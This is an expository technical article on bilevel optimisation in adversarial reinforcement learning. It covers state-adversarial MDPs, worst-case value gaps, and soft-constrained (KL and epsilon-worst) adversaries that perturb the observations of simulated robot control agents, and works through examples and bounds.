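# Bilevel optimisation in adversarial reinforcement learning: soft constraints on perturbations and bounds on worst-case value gaps

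## The agent, the adversary and the nested problem

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It chooses its actions based on what it observes, and its observations can be wrong because a sensor drifts or somebody tampers with the signal. Adversarial reinforcement learning prepares the agent for this by training it against an opponent, the adversary, that picks the most damaging distortion within some limit. The adversary may represent a real attacker or, where there is none, the worst error that noise of the same size could cause. Training then becomes a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The designer chooses the agent's behaviour in the outer problem, and the adversary responds to that choice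 in the inner one.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever sums to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

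A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted return from a starting state,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

and its action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall because the readings differ from its true position. In a simplified version, the car is always either left or right of the middle of a narrow road. Steering inward gives a reward of 1 and moves the car to the other side, while steering outward gives 0 and leaves it against the kerb. The discount factor is $\gamma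 = 0.9$, and the policy steers inward with probability 0.9 on either side. The expected reward is therefore 0.9 at every step, so $V^\pi = 9$ from both sides. Steering inward now and following the policy afterwards has an action value of $1 + 0.9\times 9 = 9.1$, compared with 8.1 for steering outward.

### Perturbed observations

Zhang and colleagues add an adversary to the MDP and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The adversary is a rule $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$. A perturbation set $B(s)$ lists the observations it may show in state $s$, so an SA-MDP has six parts: $(S, A, B, R, P, \gamma)$. When states are vectors of numbers, $B(s)$ is usually the set of points in which no coordinate differs from the true one by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The value of policy $\pi$ under adversary $\nu$ satisfies

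$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big].$$

The false observation enters this formula only through the policy. Rewards and transitions still depend on the true state. Any loss must therefore come from the agent choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They also stress that the adversary is better informed, since it knows the true state and the agent does not.

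If the car's position error is large enough to confuse the two sides, then $B(\text{left}) = B(\text{right}) = \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$. An adversary that always reports the wrong side makes the policy steer inward with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The value falls from 9 to 1, a value gap of 8.

The SA-MDP resembles two other models, the robust MDP and the partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a robust MDP, the adversary chooses among transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or a floor's friction. It does not suit a bad GPS reading, which changes what the agent observes but not where the car is. In a POMDP, the agent also sees an imperfect signal, but the probabilities linking signal to state are fixed, whereas an SA-MDP adversary chooses its distortion based on the agent's policy.

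### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Hold the policy fixed and look at the problem from the adversary's side. In state $s$ it picks a false observation $\hat s$, and the policy and the environment together then produce the next state with probability

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its "actions" are false observations and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence by penalising every observation outside $B(s)$ so heavily that no optimal adversary would use it. Standard MDP theory then implies that, in a finite problem, some deterministic, memoryless adversary is worst from every starting state. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar MDP for attackers who can alter states,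 actions and rewards as well as observations, and show that an attacker can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the equivalence into a practical attack by training the adversary with reinforcement learning, treating the agent as a black box. In one example, the agent moves through a small grid with a target and several traps, and the adversary may show it a cell next to its true one. The agent's policy is a table rather than a neural network, and without interference it reaches the target easily. Under the worst adversary, it repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy that is optimal for true states can therefore be fragile in itself, apart from any flaws in a neural network.

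The agent's and the adversary's problems are not symmetric. If the adversary is fixed and the agent learns, the agent faces a POMDP because it never sees the true state, and it may need to remember past observations to act well.

To evaluate a fixed policy in the worst case, start with any guess $V$ at the values and update it with the operator

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

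The worst-case value is the function that satisfies $V = \mathcal{L}V$, the worst-case Bellman equation. Repeated updating finds it because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a given $\hat s$, the rewards in the two sums are identical, so the sums differ only through the term $\gamma V(s')$, by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over $\hat s$ cannot widen this difference, because if two lists differ entry by entry by at most $\gamma d$, so do their smallest entries. The updated guesses therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem all guesses converge to the same unique solution. For the car, a first guess of zero becomes 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and comes within 0.01 of the true worst-case value of 1 after 44 updates.

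This works because what the adversary shows in one state doesn't restrict what it shows in another, so it can minimise separately in each state. The agent can't optimise each state separately, because its response to the observation $\hat s$ has to be the same in every true state from which the adversary can produce $\hat s$.

### The outer problem

Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the average of $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ over the starting states. The designer's problem is

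$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B(s)}\ J(\pi,\nu).$$

Zhang and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that sometimes no policy is best from every state at once, so averaging over starting states can affect which policy counts as best.

If the car steers away from the reported side with probability $q$, its unperturbed value is $10q$ and its worst-case value is $10\min(q, 1-q)$. The worst-case value is highest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 5 and the car ignores its reading and picks a side at random. If the car is equally likely to start on either side, no other memoryless policy has a higher worst-case value. But this policy also earns only 5 with unperturbed readings, half of what the car would earn with $q = 1$.

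A general bilevel problem lets the two layers pursue different objectives:

$$\max_x F(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\min_{y'} f(x,y').$$

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of two firms, a leader and a follower, is the classic case, and *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) includes a worked version. The leader announces its output, taking into account how the follower will respond. The follower then picks the output that maximises its own profit, without trying to hurt the leader. With a price of $\alpha$ minus total output and a unit cost of $c$, the leader produces $(\alpha-c)/2$ and the follower $(\alpha-c)/4$.

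When the inner player (the follower) minimises exactly what the outer player (the leader) maximises, $f = F$ and the problem is a max-min problem. All of the follower's optimal solutions then give the leader the same value. In the general form, solutions that are equally good for the follower may be very different for the leader. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic convention, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, where it breaks them against the leader. The pessimistic convention in effect adds a third level to the problem, and *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) rates it as harder.

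In a general bilevel problem, the leader's payoff can depend heavily on how the follower breaks ties. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game in which the leader's best commitment leaves the follower with tied best responses. The leader earns 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and 1.5 if it does not. In a max-min problem, ties do not affect the value of a policy because every inner solution gives the outer player the same value.

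If the adversary faces a hard limit and aims only to lower the agent's return, the problem is max-min. It takes the general bilevel form when the two objectives are not exact opposites. For instance, McMahan and colleagues allow an attacker that wants the victim to imitate a particular target policy, regardless of the effect on the victim's return. Another example is an adversary whose objective includes a penalty that the agent's objective omits.

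The Stackelberg interpretation adds an order of play. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) treats the agent as the leader, which commits to a policy, and the attacker as the follower, which sees that policy and chooses its best attack. This order suits security well because a deployed policy stays fixed while attackers study it.

Does the order matter? Moving second never hurts, so

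$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_\nu\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu).$$

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) sets the two sides equal as the condition for an equilibrium between agent and adversary. Equality requires assumptions about the problem, and it is not guaranteed in general when the policies are neural networks. In the car example, both sides equal 5 for memoryless policies, but the adversary's behaviour depends on which player commits first. An adversary that must commit first gains nothing by swapping left and right, because the agent learns to read "left" as "right". It does better to always report the same side, which leaves the agent with no information.

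### Measuring how far two distributions differ

Perturbing an observation matters only if it changes what the policy does, so the theory needs a measure of change between action distributions. The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|,$$

and it runs from 0 to 1. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

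Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ on the true observation and $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$ on a false one. The total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$, which is also the largest change in the probability of any event. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. Swapping the two distributions changes it to about 0.31, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite when an action has zero probability under $Q$ but positive probability under $P$.

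Total variation and KL divergence satisfy the inequality $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.34, slightly above the true total variation of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the inequality because total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, whereas KL has a closed formula for the Gaussian policies common in robot control. With equal variances $\sigma^2$ and a single action dimension, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Nakanishi and colleagues use divergences on the adversary's side, to penalise it for departing from a reference distribution of perturbations.

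### Why the problem is hard

This structure creates three difficulties: the strength of the adversary, the size of the loss, and an inner solution that changes with the policy.

The worst-case value assumes an adversary that finds the true minimum. Finding that minimum by updating every state in turn is feasible for a small grid but not for camera images, so in practice researchers search for a strong adversary and cannot be sure they have found the strongest. Any weaker attack makes the policy look more robust than it is. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two simulated walking robots with the best earlier method, the robots stalled and kept a small positive reward, less than a tenth of normal. Their learned adversary made the same robots run in the wrong direction and collect large negative rewards.

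The size of the loss is hard to know for the same reason. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies the value gap under the name "performance gap". Such work aims to limit the gap without solving for the adversary. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the gap is at most a constant times the policy's sensitivity, measured as the largest total variation distance between its action distributions on true and perturbed observations. In the car example, for $q \ge 1/2$, the gap is exactly ten times that distance, so a distance of 0.8 gives a gap of 8. Even a distance of 0.1 gives a gap of 1, because a small error repeated at every step accumulates over the whole horizon.

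The adversary's best reply changes with the agent's policy. The worst-case value $10\min(q,1-q)$ has a sharp corner at its maximum, $q = 1/2$. The worst adversary swaps the readings when $q$ is just above $1/2$ and reports them truthfully when $q$ is just below. Suppose the two sides take turns finding their best reply while the other is held fixed. Against the swapping adversary, the agent learns to invert its readings, $q = 0$. The adversary then switches to honest readings, the agent returns to $q = 1$, and the cycle repeats without settling at the robust solution, $q = 1/2$. Garrido-Merchán explains that a leader that anticipates the follower's reply needs an extra gradient term for how that reply will change. This term is undefined at a corner like this one. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, alternation also takes twice as many interactions with the environment, since agent and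 adversary each have to learn from fresh experience of the other.

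## Replacing a hard limit on perturbations with a penalty

The car's adversary switches abruptly from correct readings to swapped ones as $q$ passes $1/2$. It has no reason to mix the two, because a hard limit lets it show any observation in the perturbation set $B(s)$ without penalty. It therefore always shows the most damaging observation in the set, even if another is almost as bad. A hard limit also describes ordinary sensor noise poorly. Gaussian noise has no maximum, and small errors are far more common than large ones, whereas a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ rules out larger errors and treats all those within it alike.

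*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It defines a prior $p(\hat s\mid s)$, the distribution of observations that noise alone would produce in state $s$, and penalises the adversary more the further it departs from that prior.

### The penalised adversary

The adversary now chooses a probability distribution $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$ over false observations. Write

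$$V(s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a)$$

for the expected action value in true state $s$ when the agent sees $\hat s$. In each state, the soft-constrained adversary solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ \sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s\mid s)\,V(s,\hat s) + \tau\, D_f\big(\nu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The attack temperature $\tau$ is the weight on the penalty, so a small $\tau$ makes for a strong adversary. The penalty $D_f$ is an f-divergence, a family of measures of the form

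$$D_f(\nu\,\|\,p) = \sum_{\hat s} p(\hat s)\, f\!\left(\frac{\nu(\hat s)}{p(\hat s)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(x) = x\ln x$ gives the KL divergence.

The adversary still faces one hard limit. It may show only observations in the support of the prior $p$, meaning those to which $p$ gives positive probability. If $p$ is uniform on the $\varepsilon$-ball, the adversary still cannot leave the ball, but it now incurs a penalty for favouring some points inside it. If $p$ is Gaussian, the support is the whole observation space, so only the penalty restrains the adversary.

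Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) state the definition for the whole discounted return and add a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions. The bonus comes from soft actor-critic, the training algorithm they build on, and the derivations work the same way without it.

The nested problem remains max-min only if the agent's objective includes the same penalty. Otherwise it takes the general bilevel form.

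### The solution for a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the adversary's problem in one state has a closed solution. Dropping $s$ from the notation and attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s)V(\hat s) + \tau\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s)\ln\frac{\nu(\hat s)}{p(\hat s)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s)-1\Big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\nu(\hat s)$ is zero:

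$$V(\hat s) + \tau\Big(\ln\frac{\nu(\hat s)}{p(\hat s)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\nu(\hat s)$ gives $p(\hat s)\,e^{-V(\hat s)/\tau}$ times a factor that is the same for every observation. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, that factor is $1/Z$, and

$$\nu^*(\hat s) = \frac{p(\hat s)\,e^{-V(\hat s)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z = \sum_{\hat s}p(\hat s)\,e^{-V(\hat s)/\tau}.$$

The adversary takes the prior and shifts probability towards observations with low values. To find what it achieves, note that $\ln(\nu^*/p) = -V/\tau - \ln Z$. The penalty is therefore $-\sum\nu^* V - \tau\ln Z$, the two sums over $V$ cancel, and the minimum is

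$$-\tau\ln Z = -\tau\ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim p}\big[e^{-V(\hat s)/\tau}\big].$$

This quantity is a soft minimum of the values. For any other distribution $\nu$, the same algebra gives a penalised objective of $-\tau\ln Z + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)$. The last term is positive unless $\nu = \nu^*$, so $\nu^*$ is the only minimiser.

Suppose the adversary can show three observations, equally likely under the prior, with values 10, 8 and 2. The prior mean is 6.67 and the hard minimum is 2.

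| $\tau$ | Probabilities of the three observations | KL from the prior | Agent's expected value | Penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.0006 | 6.55 | 0.06 | 6.61 |
| 5 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.67 | 0.24 | 4.28 | 1.18 | 5.46 |
| 1 | 0.0003, 0.002, 0.997 | 1.08 | 2.02 | 1.08 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 (to many decimals) | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2.11 |

The soft minimum includes the adversary's penalty as well as the agent's expected value under attack. At $\tau = 5$, the expected value is 4.28 and the soft minimum is 5.46, so reporting the soft minimum as performance under attack makes the policy look better than it is.

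### Small and large temperatures

Let $m$ be the smallest value on the support of $p$. Factoring it out of the soft minimum gives

$$-\tau\ln Z = m - \tau\ln\sum_{\hat s}p(\hat s)\,e^{-(V(\hat s)-m)/\tau}.$$

No exponential in this sum exceeds 1, so the sum is at most 1. The worst observation has an exponential of exactly 1, so the sum is at least that observation's prior probability. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive prior probability, it follows that

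$$m\ \le\ -\tau\ln Z\ \le\ m + \tau\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}.$$

In the example with $\tau = 1$, the upper end is $2 + \ln 3 = 3.099$ and the soft minimum is 3.096. As $\tau$ approaches zero, both ends converge to the hard minimum, so a uniform prior on the $\varepsilon$-ball recovers the usual constraint. Nakanishi and colleagues treat the standard model as a special case for this reason.

When $\tau$ is large, the exponentials are nearly linear and the soft minimum is approximately the prior mean minus $\mathrm{Var}_p(V)/(2\tau)$. The adversary's perturbations are then close to random noise drawn from the prior. Between small and large $\tau$, the soft minimum increases with $\tau$.

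A Gaussian prior behaves differently when $\tau$ is small. Suppose the value falls linearly with slope $g$ as the observation error grows in one direction, and the prior has standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting then shifts the Gaussian's centre by $g\sigma^2/\tau$ in the harmful direction and leaves its width unchanged. With $g = 20$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 2$, the shift is 0.1, or one standard deviation. The agent loses 2 on average, the adversary's penalty is 1, and the soft value falls by 1. Reducing $\tau$ moves the centre further without limit, because a Gaussian has unbounded support. As $\tau$ shrinks, the soft value therefore approaches the worst case over all possible observations, which is rarely the worst case a designer has in mind.

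### The soft worst case over many steps

The same replacement works inside the worst-case Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, define the soft worst-case operator

$$(\mathcal{L}_\tau V)(s) = -\tau\ln\sum_{\hat s}p(\hat s\mid s)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac1\tau\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big).$$

This operator differs from the earlier operator $\mathcal{L}$ only in taking a soft minimum instead of a hard one. Its fixed point, $V_\tau$, is the lowest penalised return any adversary can achieve when the penalty applies at every step.

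Nakanishi and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this operator converges to a single solution, as applying $\mathcal{L}$ does. The argument for $\mathcal{L}$ also applies here because the soft minimum never falls when one of its entries rises, and adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the result.

How far can the soft worst-case value lie above the hard one, $V_{\text{hard}}$, when both adversaries have the same finite set of observations? Write $c = \tau\ln(1/p_{\min})$, with $p_{\min}$ now taken over all states. The one-step inequality gives

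$$V_{\text{hard}}\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_\tau V_{\text{hard}}\ \le\ V_{\text{hard}} + c.$$

Apply $\mathcal{L}_\tau$ again. On the left the values can only rise. On the right, a constant $c$ added to the next state's value comes back as $\gamma c$, so the upper limit becomes $V_{\text{hard}} + c + \gamma c$. Continuing without end sums the geometric series:

$$V_{\text{hard}}(s)\ \le\ V_\tau(s)\ \le\ V_{\text{hard}}(s) + \frac{\tau\ln(1/p_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

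The agent's actual return against the soft adversary lies in the same interval. It can't fall below the hard worst case, because the soft adversary uses only permitted observations, and it can't exceed $V_\tau$, because the penalty is never negative.

For the car that steers inward with probability 0.9, suppose the prior reports left or right with equal probability. The hard worst-case value is 1, and the prior alone gives a value of 5. At $\tau = 0.1$ the soft value is 1.69, almost equal to its upper limit of $1 + 10\times 0.1\ln 2$. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is 3.55, against a limit of 4.47. At $\tau = 1$ it is 4.22, but the limit of 7.93 is no longer useful because the soft value cannot exceed the value of 5 under the prior.

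The penalty also removes the abrupt switch at $q = 1/2$. The soft adversary reports the wrong side with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2q-1)/\tau})$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this probability is 0.5 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.73 for $q = 0.55$. Because it changes smoothly with $q$, the adversary's response can be differentiated.

The upper limit is loose on realistic problems. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 numbers in its state. Dividing each into ten levels and taking a uniform prior gives $\ln(1/p_{\min}) = 11\ln 10 \approx 25$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 2$, the settings that Nakanishi and colleagues use for Hopper, the upper limit on the gap between the soft and hard values is about 5,000. Typical discounted returns are 300 to 500, according to the same paper. The soft value may well be much closer to the hard one, but this argument is not enough to prove it.

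### Continuous observations

With continuous observations, there is no upper limit. Each point has probability zero under a density, so $p_{\min} = 0$ and its logarithm is infinite.

The failure is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the value is 10 for nearly every observation and 0 in a small region with prior probability one in a million. The hard minimum is 0. At $\tau = 1$ the soft minimum is 9.98, because reaching the region would incur a penalty of $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ but lower the value by only 10. Shrinking the region brings the soft minimum arbitrarily close to 10, while the hard minimum stays at 0. If the bad region is a single point, the soft adversary misses it at every temperature.

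A smoothness assumption repairs the argument by guaranteeing that the neighbours of a bad observation are bad too. Suppose $V(s,\hat s)$ changes by at most $L$ times the largest coordinate change in $\hat s$, and the prior is uniform over a cube of half-width $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions. Points within $r$ of the worst observation have values of at most $m + Lr$. Even if the worst observation sits in a corner, those points have prior probability of at least $(r/2\varepsilon)^n$, as long as $r\le 2\varepsilon$. Concentrating on them gives

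$$-\tau\ln Z\ \le\ m + Lr + \tau n\ln\frac{2\varepsilon}{r}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $r = \tau n/L$, provided this is no larger than $2\varepsilon$, and it then exceeds $m$ by $\tau n\,[1+\ln(2\varepsilon L/\tau n)]$. If $L$ holds for the hard worst-case values in every state, dividing this excess by $1-\gamma$ extends the bound to the whole horizon. The excess vanishes as $\tau$ goes to zero, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Neural networks can have very large $L$, and adversarial examples exist because these networks commonly have small regions of bad behaviour.

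### A price instead of a budget

A designer might find it more natural to cap the adversary's departure from the prior than to charge for it. With a KL budget $\beta$, the adversary's problem in one state is

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[V]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,p)\le\beta.$$

The Lagrangian of the problem with a KL budget $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}_\nu[V] + \tau\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,p)-\beta)$, where the temperature $\tau$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For fixed $\tau$, this is the penalised objective minus the constant $\tau\beta$. Because the problem is convex, each budget that restrains the adversary has a matching temperature, which is the $\tau$ that maximises $-\tau\ln Z - \tau\beta$. In the three-observation example, a budget of 0.24 corresponds to $\tau = 5$ and a budget of 1.08 to $\tau = 1$. With a budget of $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ or more, the adversary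 can show the worst observation with certainty, so the cap no longer restrains it.

This correspondence holds for one state at a time. Consider a second state in which the three observations have values 10, 9.8 and 9.2, so the possible damage is a tenth as large. With a KL budget of 0.24 in each state, the adversary shows the worst observation two-thirds of the time in both. With a temperature of $\tau = 5$ in each state, the KL is 0.24 in the first but only about 0.002 in the second, because the adversary perturbs more where it can do more harm. Using one temperature for all states corresponds to a single budget on the discounted sum of KL over a whole trajectory, which the adversary can divide among states as it likes. This is a reasonable model of an attacker with limited opportunities, who may save them for critical moments, but not of a faulty sensor, whose errors aren't timed to do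 harm.

The penalty coefficient $\tau$ has to scale with the rewards. The solution depends on $V/\tau$, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, $\tau$ must also be multiplied by ten to get the same adversary. Adding a constant to all the values in a state doesn't change the adversary, so the spread of values across observations matters but their overall level does not. In their 2025 experiments, Nakanishi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 8 for HalfCheetah, 2 for Hopper and 4 for Walker2d and Ant, all of them simulated robots with unnormalised rewards. They call these settings reasonable given the typical size of discounted returns, but the spread of values is a better guide. At $\tau = 4$, an observation whose value is lower by 4 gains a factor of about 2.7 in probability relative to the prior. The adversary's strength therefore depends on how much the value varies within the noise, which differs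 between robots and between policies on the same robot.

*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) also calibrates its penalty weight separately for each environment and policy algorithm. Its KL term compares the agent's action distributions with and without the attack, instead of comparing observations with a prior. This discourages large changes in behaviour, which matter because the method estimates harm from the states that the unperturbed policy visits, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the attack leads the agent to very different states. Since the penalty measures disruption to the agent's actions rather than the plausibility of a sensor reading, a bizarre observation that leaves those actions unchanged incurs no penalty, while a tiny change that reverses them incurs a large one.

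### Mixing the worst observation with noise

Other f-divergences produce adversaries of different shapes. Nakanishi and colleagues consider the α-divergences, for which

$$f_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^\alpha - 1 - \alpha(x-1)}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. For $\alpha < 1$ the adversary's solution is

$$\nu^*(\hat s) = p(\hat s)\left(\frac{\tau}{(1-\alpha)\,\big(\xi + V(\hat s) - m\big)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

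where $\xi$ is the positive number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weights now fall as a power of the distance from the minimum instead of exponentially. If $\alpha$ is strongly negative, the power is close to zero, so most observations receive nearly equal weight and only the worst stands out. With values 10, 8 and 2, $\tau = 5$ and $\alpha = -9$, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.26 and 0.49, compared with 0.13, 0.20 and 0.67 for KL.

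That shape suggests a simpler adversary, which Nakanishi and colleagues call the epsilon-worst attack (EpsA). It shows the worst observation with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise draws uniform noise from the $\varepsilon$-ball:

$$\nu = \kappa\,\delta_{\text{worst}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{Uniform}(B(s)),$$

where $\delta_{\text{worst}}$ puts all its probability on the worst observation. In practice a few steps of gradient descent on the action value supply an approximate worst observation. Nakanishi and colleagues say that the attack is not conceptually new and compare it to ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent usually takes its best-looking action and occasionally a random one.

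$\kappa$ is only loosely linked to the divergence. Making $\alpha$ more negative at a fixed temperature flattens the whole distribution, including its peak. At $\alpha = -99$ and $\tau = 5$, the three probabilities are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of only about 0.05. Nakanishi and colleagues set $\kappa$ directly and raise it during training to 0.8 or 1. At $\kappa = 1$ there is no noise, and the adversary is again the hard-constrained one.

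EpsA is easier to interpret than the KL adversary. The value of one step is $\kappa$ times the minimum plus $1-\kappa$ times the average, or 4.33 in the example with $\kappa = 0.5$. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the adversary, since $\kappa$ is a probability. Its Bellman operator is a contraction because neither a minimum nor an average widens the difference between two value estimates.

Its distance from the hard worst case is also simple to bound. If the average and minimum hard worst-case values over observations differ by at most $\Delta$ in any state, the same geometric series gives

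$$V_{\text{hard}}\ \le\ V_\kappa\ \le\ V_{\text{hard}} + \frac{(1-\kappa)\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound does not contain $p_{\min}$ and holds for continuous observations. But it assumes the adversary finds the true worst observation, and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead.

### Sampling the KL adversary

With continuous observations, the normalising constant $Z$ is an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The soft worst attack (SofA) of Nakanishi and colleagues approximates the KL adversary in four steps:

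1. Draw $N$ observations from the prior.
2. Draw one action from the policy for each, and look up its action value in the true state.
3. Weight each observation by $e^{-Q/\tau}$ and divide by the sum of the weights.
4. Pick one observation with those probabilities and show it to the agent.

They use $N = 64$. The procedure needs no gradients, evaluates all the samples in parallel, and works for priors with gaps or other awkward shapes. When used to attack a trained agent, it uses the agent's ordinary action values, which are calculated as if nobody will interfere later. Values that allow for future attacks would make the attack stronger, but an attacker may not know whether the agent's training accounted for perturbations.

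Nakanishi and colleagues warn that the approximation is biased and has high variance, particularly when the prior is far from the adversary's preferred distribution. The estimate of the soft minimum is $-\tau$ times the logarithm of a sample average. Because minus the logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this estimate is too high on average. With a single sample, the average estimate is the prior mean at any temperature. In the three-observation example with $\tau = 1$, two samples give 5.32 on average, compared with the true value of 3.10.

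More samples help, but they can still miss rare harmful observations. If harmful observations have a total prior probability of 1%, then 64 draws miss all of them 53% of the time. At 0.1%, they miss all of them 94% of the time. Since the sampled adversary can use only the observations it has drawn, setting $\tau$ to zero gives the worst of 64 random observations rather than the worst in the support.

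Drawing just one action per observation introduces an error in the opposite direction. The exact adversary compares average action values, while the sampled one also favours observations for which the policy happened to draw a bad action. It behaves partly as if it could choose the agent's random actions, which makes the estimated value too low. The net effect depends on how random the policy is.

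In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues replaced sampling with a second neural network trained to imitate $\nu^*$. They minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)$, which doesn't require computing $Z$ because $Z$ only adds a constant. By the identity for the penalised objective, the adversary's objective exceeds the true soft minimum by $\tau$ times any divergence that remains, so an imperfect network also makes the adversary too weak.

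Sampled attacks can still do great damage. Nakanishi and colleagues trained standard agents without defences on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 as the prior. The median return was 13,111 without noise and 3,076 with the noise alone. Under SofA it fell to 1,747 at temperature $\tau = 24$, 423 at $\tau = 4$ and 38 at $\tau = 1$. Lowering the temperature therefore tests a fixed policy against progressively stronger attacks, though here unselected noise had already removed about three-quarters of the return.

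### What the penalty gives up

The adversary cannot produce an observation that the prior rules out, whatever the temperature. If $p$ is uniform on a ball of radius 0.15, a sensor fault that produces an error of 0.2 never appears, however small $\tau$ is. A Gaussian prior avoids this problem in principle, but it can penalise realistic faults too heavily for the adversary to use them. Suppose the prior treats Hopper's 11 coordinates as independent, while a real fault shifts all of them by three standard deviations at once. Moving the prior's mean that far gives a KL divergence of $11\times 9/2 = 49.5$, so at $\tau = 2$ the adversary would produce the fault only if it reduced the value by more than 99. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the designer models the noise, including its correlations.

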